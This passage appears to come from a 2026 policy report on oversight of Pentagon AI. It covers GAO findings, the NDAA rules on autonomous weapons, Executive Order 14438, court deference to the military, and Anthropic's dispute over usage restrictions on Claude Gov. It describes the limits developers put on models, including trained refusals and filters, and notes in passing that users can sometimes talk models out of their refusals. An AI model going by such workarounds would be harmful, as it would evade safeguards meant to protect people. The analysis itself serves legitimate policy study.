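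Six officials had identified risks, which is encouraging because the tenets are partly meant to help find them. The other four may have safer systems, or they may not have looked for risks. Some projects were still at an early stage, which could explain why three officials didn't know about monitoring, but planning for monitoring early takes less work than adding it later.

The division could have helped with such questions, but in February 2026 it had filled only three of its ten authorized posts. If three people shared 378 projects equally, each would have about two working days a year for each project. The services employ their own responsible-AI staff, so the division doesn't have to check every project itself. But the council that brings these people together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that collaboration would have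 eased problems they had in those months. The Air Force, for instance, struggled to learn what others were doing while it built its own governance system, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

The division's position would be awkward even with a full staff. Officials told GAO that the division's job was to speed up the adoption of AI by building trust through rigorous assessment, while also removing regulatory barriers. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the whole AI office, which had reported directly to the deputy secretary, under the undersecretary for research and engineering. GAO says the division gives guidance and the services carry it out, and nothing in its description suggests that the division can stop a project or impose other consequences. The division also has little information, and its standard is only a memo.

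GAO recommended that the AI office deal with the shortage of staff and write a charter setting out the council's duties and how often it meets. The Pentagon agreed to both, but its officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. On 22 October, only eight days after the report came out, a GAO representative said the department had done neither.

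GAO can't compel the Pentagon to act either. It asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out older recommendations, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. One is to define what each organisation does. Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, had complained at a hearing in May 2025 that the Pentagon often had "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". Another recommendation is to set a timetable for identifying the department's AI specialists, because GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the department couldn't fully identify them.

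### Do reviews slow the Pentagon down?

Hegseth argues against more review on the grounds that delay also gets people killed. In a speech at SpaceX in January 2026, he said that the Pentagon works on "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". Rivals may not wait for the United States to finish its reviews. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous and that can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator.

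Defences against drones are Hegseth's best example, since soldiers without them may die while officials deliberate. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he issued a memo in November to reform the long approval processes for buying and fielding such weapons. But Directive 3000.09 does not require senior review for supervised weapons that shoot down drones attacking a base, so that review does not delay them. His complaint about procurement may be fair without being a reason to weaken the oversight of autonomy.

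On responsible AI, however, the GAO study found that officials had more trouble when the council stopped meeting. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should mean the same as "operationally effective AI", because testing teaches soldiers what a system can and can't do. Soldiers who understand a system may adopt it sooner. But GAO did not measure this, and neither GAO nor Daniels shows that a project with more review reached the forces faster.

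The Pentagon may not have the evidence to determine what delays its AI projects. In an earlier review, GAO found that the agencies it examined, including the Department of Defense, were not yet systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. Without a record of those lessons, officials can't easily tell whether a project waited for a safety review, a contract, money or a supplier.

Some testing can take place during development. In September 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer instructed programmes to plan tests early and connect operational evaluations to the automated process that builds and delivers software, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. This should shorten the wait at the end, but it is less useful for a frontier model that a company has finished training before the Pentagon sees it.

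Where a review does cause delay, its value depends on how likely the system is to fail. Suppose a new weapon would save five soldiers a month, so a three-month review would mean 15 more deaths. Suppose also that a hidden defect would kill 200 people, and the review would catch it half the time. If the chance of a defect is 10%, the review saves 10 lives on average (0.10 × 0.5 × 200), fewer than the delay loses. If the chance is 20%, it saves 20. The review saves more lives than it loses only if the chance is above 15%. Hegseth could therefore be right about some systems and wrong about others, but to tell which, he needs an estimate of how often each one fails. The test office, whose budget his department wants to cut, produces such estimates.

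## Oversight by Congress and the courts

Congress, not Hegseth, will decide whether the test office keeps its budget. Congress can also limit the secretary's powers by law, refuse his requests for money and reject the people he wants in senior posts, none of which an inspector inside the Pentagon can do.

### What Congress can do about a secret programme

In the earlier hypothetical, an intelligence agency's AI system finds hidden missile launchers. Congress could supervise the agency through authorization, appropriations, reporting duties, subpoenas and confirmations.

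Authorization means passing laws that set up programmes and limit what they may do. The main such law for the armed forces is the NDAA. Congress could use it to require a person to check every launcher the system finds before anyone fires at it. Committees put rules for secret programmes in classified annexes, and they often write the public parts of bills in private too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee considered the whole fiscal 2027 bill in closed session before approving it 18–9.

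The Constitution forbids the government to spend money that Congress hasn't appropriated, so Congress can end a programme by refusing to fund it. It can also withhold money until officials hand over information. House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *FY26 NDAA Highlights* describes one such condition, which withheld funds until the defense secretary supplied unredacted videos of strikes in Latin America and copies of classified orders. A committee could demand an AI system's test results in the same way, but it can't refuse money for a programme it doesn't know about.

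Reporting duties are supposed to prevent that. The Pentagon must report every year to the defence committees on its most closely guarded programmes, known as "special access programmes". But for a few of these, the defence secretary may inform only the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. Those members may have no technical training, and they can't ask their usual experts to assess a claim that the system "reliably" finds launchers.

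Congress can punish officials who report late. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, finds that the Senate's draft contains many reporting requirements and restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. The table of contents in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) lists two limits on travel money for the undersecretary for research and engineering, who supervises the Pentagon's AI office. Losing travel money is a mild penalty, but it affects the official rather than soldiers waiting for equipment.

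A subpoena orders someone to testify or produce documents, and a committee's majority normally decides whether to issue one. Enforcing it against an unwilling administration is slow. The House subpoenaed Donald Trump's former White House counsel, Don McGahn, in 2019, but he did not testify until 2021, after a lawsuit and a change of president. An AI developer could replace its model several times during a delay that long.

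The Senate must confirm the secretary of defense, his deputy, the undersecretaries and four-star commanders. Senators can ask a nominee how he would supervise an AI system and refuse to confirm him if he won't answer. They lose most of this leverage once he is in office, and they have none over the head of the AI office, whose post doesn't require confirmation.

### The Senate committee's rules for military AI

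In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote rules for autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act. According to the Arms Control Association, most of the text came from two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and supported AI agents.

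The draft would write into law much of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Hegseth could then no longer withdraw those rules on his own, and his Barrier Removal Board couldn't waive them.

It keeps the directive's vague phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Coons's own bill (Office of Senator Coons, 2026) sorts weapons into two levels by the risk to human life or safety if they failed. The risk would be little or none for Level 1 weapons and moderate to high for Level 2 weapons. A drone carrying explosives would presumably be Level 2 whether it had two seconds or two hours to choose a target. The levels would therefore sort weapons by danger without settling how much human judgment the dangerous ones need.

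The draft also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Small Wars Journal (2026) attributes this measure to Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot. Holding commanders responsible for strikes they could not stop would do little to protect anyone, so the draft's practical requirements matter more.

One requirement is that operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control if it fails. This is easy to require of Maven, which runs on a network, but harder to require of a drone whose radio link the enemy has jammed, because no order to stop can reach it. The Pentagon might argue that a timer that ends the attack is enough. Whether a timer satisfies the law could determine which drones the forces can use against an enemy with good jammers.

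Another is that systems must keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. After the strike on the school in Minab, such a record could have shown investigators which database entry the planners relied on and how old it was. The logic will be harder to record, because a system can store what a model received and proposed but not why the model proposed it.

The draft would also create a repository of incidents, covering failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Aviation regulators have long collected reports of near misses because they are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes. The repository could supply the failure rates that Hegseth would need to judge whether a review is worth the delay. Its value would depend on what the forces report, and officers could leave out Minab, for example, by classifying it as a human error in an old database.

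The test office would have to make sure systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. The committee would give more work to an office that Hegseth is shrinking.

The committee's clearest rule forbids using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The draft doesn't include the ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. A ban on launch decisions also doesn't prevent false warnings. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the warning was false. A president with only minutes to decide, who trusted an AI system more than Petrov trusted his, could start a war by mistake without violating the ban.

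Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. That should stop a defence intelligence agency from using a model to profile ten million Americans. But the Arms Control Association finds the draft's protections less specific than those in rival bills from Democratic senators. General wording would leave Pentagon lawyers to decide, for instance, whether buying and searching a database counts as monitoring. Rules for the Pentagon would also not bind the FBI or the immigration agencies.

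### The House version and the bill's progress

The House version covers military AI in much less detail. It would require the Pentagon to update its own directive and take into account many of the subjects in the Senate draft. The Pentagon would choose the standard by which others judge it, and could change that standard later. The advantage of the House approach is that officials can correct a bad rule quickly, while a definition in a statute may stay in force long after the technology has changed. Congress could reduce that problem by putting a few duties, such as keeping records, in the statute and leaving the technical details to the Pentagon.

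The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service, and attached an unrelated bill on voter eligibility. Eight days earlier, the Senate had failed to bring its own version to the floor, in a 50–46 vote that fell short of the 60 votes needed to end debate. LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) lists another motion to take up the Senate bill, on 27 July, as the last action.

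Negotiators from both chambers were still working on the final text of the defense bill on 28 November, when Huber (2026), in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal*, urged them to examine the strategy behind it. Congress had not enacted the bill by early December, which is late but not unusual. In 2025 the House agreed to the final text of that year's bill on 10 December, the Senate followed on 17 December, and Trump signed it the next day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*.

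Negotiators could easily drop the AI rules. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, doubted that the final bill would include major changes to let the forces repair more of their own equipment, even though both chambers had included such provisions. The detailed AI rules are in only one chamber's draft. If negotiators drop them, or the bill fails to pass before this Congress ends, the Democrats who wrote them can try again in January, but Trump could veto the resulting bill.

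### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced a new command for drones and robots on 30 September, before Congress had agreed to it. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Hegseth wants it to have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", roughly the powers an armed service has to buy its own equipment and train its own people. He set 1 October 2027 as the target date and said the department would ask Congress for the necessary legislation. Each armed service would set up its own component of the command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

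Senators had already proposed a similar command. *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026) reported in June that the Armed Services Committee's draft would create a robot warfare command under a four-star officer. It would train forces and write doctrine, but its forces would operate through the other combatant commands. The dispute is therefore more about who designs the command and how much independence it gets than about whether to have one.

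A memo of 30 November gave officials until 31 December to confer with Congress about the command's powers. It also described the command's mission as already approved. If Congress passes nothing, Hegseth could probably still do a lot by delegating powers he already has. He can move staff into a headquarters and tell existing offices to take direction from it. A standing law also lets the president establish combatant commands, and Trump used it to revive Space Command in 2019.

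Hegseth needs Congress to fund his new autonomous command. Myers (2026) reported in October, in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, that the start-up funds were to come from a reconciliation bill that might not pass. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass some spending by a simple majority. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, the administration wanted to use it for $350 billion of defence spending, including $53.6 billion to expand drone production and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure.

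Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reported that by early December that bill seemed to have reached a dead end. Senate appropriators had put $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone weapons into the ordinary spending bill. That is about 12% of what the administration had wanted for drone production alone, though the categories don't match exactly. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that the legal authority was uncertain too.

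Hegseth also needs the Senate to confirm a four-star commander. Vincent reports that the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice by 7 January, four days after the new Congress meets. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so they will run the confirmation hearing. They could ask the nominee which of the command's weapons would need senior review, and delay the vote until they get an answer.

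Congress's silence has not stopped Hegseth from building the command, though it may keep the command small. It also leaves unclear whether he is defying Congress. If the final NDAA merely omits the command, he can say that Congress never objected, but a provision forbidding him to spend money on it would make the objection explicit.

### Executive Order 14438

The new Democratic majority can investigate without Trump's signature, which it would need to pass a law. Minority members can write to companies and agencies, but they usually can't compel an answer. From 3 January, the majority's committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas.

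Trump signed Executive Order 14438 on 20 November, 17 days after the elections. It covers all federal contractors and subcontractors, which number in the tens of thousands according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House*. According to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026), a contractor must immediately notify the White House and its contracting agency of any congressional request, including those already pending, about its communications or work with the executive branch. The contractor must then follow instructions to withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers privileged. Executive privilege is the president's right to keep some of the executive branch's discussions confidential.

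Suppose that in February 2027 the House Armed Services Committee asks a developer how often its model, which Palantir has built into Maven, mistakes schools for barracks. The developer has to report the request at once, and Palantir, as the main contractor, has to make sure that it does. The strength of any claim of privilege would depend on what the committee wants:

| The committee asks for | Claim of executive privilege |
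|---|---|
| Tests the developer ran for its own purposes | Weak, because they are a company's records and reveal no official's advice |
| The signed contract | Weak, because it records a decision and not the discussion before it |
| Emails in which Pentagon officials debate relaxing a usage restriction | Stronger, because they show how officials reached a decision |
| Logs of how soldiers used the model | Probably weak, but the logs may be classified, and the developer may not have them |

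A developer already needs the government's permission to release classified information, so the order would mainly affect unclassified material, such as test results and contract terms. A committee can often learn from this material that something is wrong.

Even where the claim is weak, the developer may wait for instructions before it answers. MeriTalk's *Trump Contractor Order Draws House Democratic Pushback, Raises Legal Questions* reports a law firm's warning that the order sets no deadline for the White House to respond. The article also cites lawyers who are unsure whether the order covers requests from GAO. If it does, Congress's auditors might also have to wait.

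If the committee then issues a subpoena, the developer has to disobey either Congress or the executive branch. If it hands over the emails, it could lose its contracts and be barred from new ones, though *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress* (Higham, 2026) notes that agencies must consider these penalties but need not impose them. If it withholds the emails, it could be held in contempt of Congress, and *New Executive Order* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) finds no express protection against that charge in the order. *Trump’s new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress’ oversight authority* (Tillipman, 2026) describes the choice as one between an immediate "existential risk" to a contractor's business and contempt proceedings later.

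The White House poses the more immediate threat. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute contempt of Congress, and it is unlikely to charge a company for obeying the president. But prosecutors generally have five years to bring a charge, so the next president's Justice Department could bring one after January 2029. A frontier AI company with millions of civilian customers could survive losing its federal contracts, while a firm that sells mainly to the Pentagon might not. AI developers may therefore be better able than most contractors to answer Congress.

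Contractors' employees can also disclose misconduct to Congress themselves. In FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*, Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law, says the law that protects people from reprisal for such disclosures doesn't protect a company that loses its contract for answering a committee. An engineer who knew of concealed test failures might therefore be safer going to Congress than her employer would be, provided she revealed nothing classified.

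The White House argues in the order that officials will stop sharing sensitive information with contractors if they expect Congress to read their messages, and that programmes will suffer. It also accuses congressional leaders of harassing private companies, and claims that coordination will spare contractors duplicated legal work. The first argument has some force, because an official who wants to warn a developer about a flaw in a model might hesitate to put it in writing. A company may also not realise that a document is privileged, so asking it to notify the government isn't unreasonable in itself.

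Robert Garcia, the Democrat likely to chair the House Oversight Committee, objects that contractors will need White House permission to comply with oversight. That overstates the order a little, because it doesn't forbid them to hand over material that isn't privileged, but a review with no deadline can have nearly the same effect. Lawyers at two firms also doubt that a contracting agency can claim the privilege in place of the president. Trump has a personal interest in the outcome, since Democrats plan to investigate Pentagon money that has gone to companies linked to his family.

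Tillipman calls the order "clearly unconstitutional". Her objection to its breadth is persuasive, but her certainty is less so, because judges have usually avoided deciding such disputes. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for letters in which the FBI had asked for help with wiretaps, and the Justice Department sued to stop the company from complying. The appeals court declined to rule for either side and pressed them to negotiate. In 1977 it set out a compromise that let congressional staff inspect a sample. A committee and an AI developer might well end up with a similar compromise, months after the request.

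### Why courts seldom review military AI

People harmed by a military AI system face more obstacles in court than a congressional committee does. They first need standing, which requires showing that the government's action caused them a concrete injury. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to surveillance under Section 702 because the lawyers and journalists who sued couldn't prove that the government would intercept their messages. Someone flagged by a secret model would have the same difficulty. Individual members of Congress usually lack standing too, since the Court held in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) that they generally can't sue merely because a law has reduced their power.

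A plaintiff who has standing may still be unable to get the evidence. The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold information whose disclosure would endanger national security. It comes mainly from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), in which widows of civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused because the plane had been testing secret equipment, and the Supreme Court accepted this without reading the report. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures and revealed little about the equipment. A family suing over an AI targeting error would need the system's logs and test results, and the government could claim the privilege for those too.

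The record-keeping that the Senate committee proposes would therefore help families less than it would help Congress. A judge could make the logs more useful to families by reading them privately before ruling on the government's claim of privilege. The justices in *Reynolds* chose not to review the disputed documents this way.

Judges also defer to the armed forces on military questions. After National Guard troops killed four students at Kent State University in 1970, other students asked the courts to supervise the Guard's training and weapons. The Supreme Court refused in *Gilligan v. Morgan* (1973) because the Constitution leaves such matters to Congress and the president. A lawsuit asking judges to review how the Pentagon tests a targeting model would probably fail for the same reason.

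The closest precedent for Minab is a 1998 American missile strike in Sudan on a pharmaceutical factory that the government had linked to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. The owners said the strike was a mistake and sued. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that judges could not decide whether the strike was justified because that was a political question. In 2017 the same court dismissed a case about two Yemeni men killed in a drone strike. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that precedent required the dismissal, but she asked who would check such power if judges didn't, and called congressional oversight "a joke".

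Some of this restraint is justified, because judges can't assess a target in the middle of a battle and an enemy could use lawsuits to learn how a system works. These reasons are much weaker years after a strike, or when the question is whether officials followed a rule that Congress wrote. A statute requiring records of target selection would give a court a more definite standard than its own view of military necessity, although Congress would probably have to say who may sue.

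Courts are more willing to act when the government harms an identifiable person or company inside the United States. Okello Chatrie could challenge the search of his location data because prosecutors used the data against him, and Judge Breyer could hear witnesses describe what troops had done in Los Angeles. Anthropic could challenge its designation as a supply-chain risk in court because the Pentagon had named the company and its lost business was easy to show.

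## When the developer sets limits

Anthropic's lawsuits grew out of two usage restrictions. Usage restrictions are limits that a developer sets, in a contract or in a model's training, on what customers may do with the model. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. Whether a usage restriction can work as a veto depends on how the developer can enforce it.

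### Which limits work on government systems

A developer can write a limit into a contract, train the model to refuse, filter requests and answers, control updates, or withdraw the service.

A contract term can cover a whole programme, so a ban on profiling Americans in bulk applies even if each search looks harmless. But the developer has to find out about a breach before it can complain, and it may have only a reseller's assurance that there hasn't been one.

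Developers train a model to refuse certain requests by rewarding it for declining them. The model keeps this tendency wherever it is deployed, including on a network with no internet connection. But a model usually processes one conversation at a time, and a request to match a home and an office to a name looks the same whether it is an investigator's only one that day or one of ten million. Refusals are therefore a poor way to enforce a ban on mass surveillance. Models also refuse legitimate requests by mistake, and persistent users can sometimes persuade them to answer requests they were trained to refuse.

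Filters are separate programs that scan requests and answers and can block them. Whoever runs the servers can usually switch the filters off. A developer that controls updates can change what the next version will do, or not offer one. It can also withdraw the service.

The best public evidence on which of these still work in the Pentagon comes from the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin described Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security agencies:

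| Limit | When the developer runs the model | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term | Binding, and the developer can look for breaches | Binding, but Anthropic can't see what users ask |
| Trained refusal | Works, with mistakes | Still works, because it is part of the model |
| Filter | Can block a request | Records risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and blocks nothing |
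| Control of updates | The developer can replace the model when it likes | The Pentagon and its suppliers test each new model, and the Pentagon decides when to install it |
| Withdrawal | Takes effect at once | Anthropic can't shut down an installed model, only stop supplying new ones |

Much of this comes from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public-sector business, but the government did not rebut it. On these facts, Anthropic does not control Claude Gov once the Pentagon has installed it, because it can't change the model, restrict it or switch it off. Anthropic influences the model earlier, in training, and has some leverage later, because a model that never changes soon falls behind its rivals. Refusing to supply the next version could hurt the Pentagon within months, but it could not stop a strike.

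### From "any lawful use" to the March designations

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its public terms and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

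In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept an "any lawful use" clause. Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions.

Amodei gave different reasons for limiting Claude's use in weapons and in surveillance. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. On surveillance, he wrote that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways the law had not foreseen. The first reason would no longer apply if Claude became reliable enough, but the second grows stronger as models improve.

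The two sides also disagreed about exceptions. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get one. He later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Approving exceptions to two rules would give the company much less control than a role in every decision, but a commander who urgently needed an exception might not care about the difference.

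Hegseth's strategy of 9 January then made "any lawful use" the standard term for the whole department. Suspicion grew after an Anthropic executive asked a software supplier about Claude's use in an operation. Press reports that Anthropic put in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Michael took the question as a challenge to the mission, but Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to this use of Claude.

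Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Claude both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

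Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to order such a boycott.

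On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, also wrote the risk assessment, although Pentagon regulations assign that job to the undersecretary for intelligence. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract: "I think we are very close here."

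### Why the two courts disagreed

Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that challenges under the two laws go to different courts. Anthropic challenged the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252, a law about Pentagon purchases, in Lin's trial court in California, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's boycott. It had to challenge the designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

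Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin read this as covering covert attacks, not a supplier that openly insists on its terms. She also found that the government had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand, and that the record did not show officials had considered milder measures, which the law requires.

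Her central finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. A company that claims retaliation has to show that its protected speech was a substantial reason for the government's action, and the government then has to show that it would have taken the same action without that speech. Michael had written that the risk increased when Anthropic engaged in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth had announced the punishment in a post about the company's "arrogance". The two restrictions had been in force for two years without anyone in the Pentagon calling them a security risk.

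The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes the court weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases during a war. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures together could cost it several billion dollars in 2026.

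On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that Anthropic thought the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" showed that the whole list required a bad motive. Katsas held instead that "manipulate" can be neutral, and that a developer manipulates a model by training it to refuse tasks. RedState reports that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant.

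The difference in wording explains how Anthropic could win under one law and lose under the other, but not why the courts disagreed about Hegseth's motives. Katsas found that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic because it refused an essential contract term, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. That finding has some support, since Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment and the government acted only when he rejected its terms. But Lin's finding is more persuasive, because the government had to show that it would also have designated a company that refused quietly, and Michael's complaint about the press makes that hard to believe.

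The courts also treated the technical facts differently. The government first claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, then dropped that claim and argued that the company might hide new limits in a future version. Government lawyers told Lin that the Pentagon feared this whatever the contract said. If so, signing would not have removed the risk, although Hegseth had offered to spare Anthropic if it signed. The D.C. Circuit thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could supply updates, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority also pointed to tasks that Claude had refused. The refusal that government lawyers cited repeatedly in California occurred when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency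 to fix the problem.

Every developer trains its models and supplies updates, so the majority's reasoning could apply to any model that refuses anything. Henderson warned that a contractor must now "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", MeriTalk reports. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer ask whether a logistics company would become a supply-chain risk by refusing to send unprotected staff into a war zone. The law requires the secretary to find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. But the majority accepted Hegseth's finding on that point with little discussion, so this safeguard depends largely on the secretary's restraint.

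Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. On 13 October Anthropic petitioned the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that reaches every contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026).

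The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Such petitions usually fail, but Morse expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile, the second designation stays in force despite Lin's ruling, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to keep complying with it.

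### Google, Microsoft and the companies that agreed

In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, and that June Google said it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Palantir continued the work on Maven, so Google's withdrawal changed who built the system but did not stop it. In February 2025 Google removed both commitments from its principles, which it could do without approval from voters or customers.

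Microsoft had more success with a narrower step. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians. After an internal review, the company announced on 25 September that it had cut off the unit's access to some storage and AI services.

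Microsoft could do this because the recordings were in its own data centres, whereas Anthropic cannot shut off its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. But Microsoft acted only after journalists exposed the programme, and the Guardian reported that the unit had by then moved the data elsewhere. Even a company that owns the servers may not know what a military customer keeps on them, especially if it has promised not to look.

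Anthropic's rivals accepted versions of the clause it had refused. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed in February 2026 to allow all lawful uses of its models on classified systems, with no publicly known exceptions. OpenAI announced its own agreement hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. It said the contract allowed all lawful purposes but tied them to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons in force at the time, so that later changes would not loosen the terms. OpenAI also said it would run its models from the cloud, keep its own filters and involve security-cleared staff. After criticism, it added a ban on deliberately using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses purchased data.

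Press reports in April described a similar agreement with Google for classified work. It reportedly allows use of Google's AI for any lawful government purpose and gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. It also reportedly states that the AI is not intended for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. "Not intended for" is weaker than a prohibition, and "appropriate" leaves the Pentagon as much discretion as the same word does in the department's directive on autonomous weapons.

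Amodei told his staff that the safety measures in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater", according to a leaked memo that Lin describes. That criticism seems too harsh if OpenAI does run the filters, since Anthropic has no working filter on Claude Gov. It would be fair if OpenAI must allow every request that the Pentagon's lawyers call lawful. Outsiders can't tell which is true without the full contract. If the filters can block a lawful request, OpenAI is "manipulating" its product in Katsas's sense just as Anthropic did, and the Pentagon has accepted from OpenAI what it called a security risk in Anthropic's case.

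An "any lawful use" clause also does not specify who decides what is lawful. In practice, the Pentagon's lawyers decide first, often in secret, and judges seldom review military operations afterwards. A company that signs the clause mostly agrees to accept the executive branch's interpretation of the law.

### The case for leaving the decision to elected officials

Michael welcomed the D.C. Circuit's ruling because, as he saw it, companies could no longer "insert their opinions in the chain of command", MeriTalk reports. The argument behind this view runs roughly as follows:

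1. In a democracy, officials whom voters can remove should decide how the armed forces operate.
2. A developer that restricts a military model makes some of those decisions itself.
3. Voters can't remove the developer's executives.
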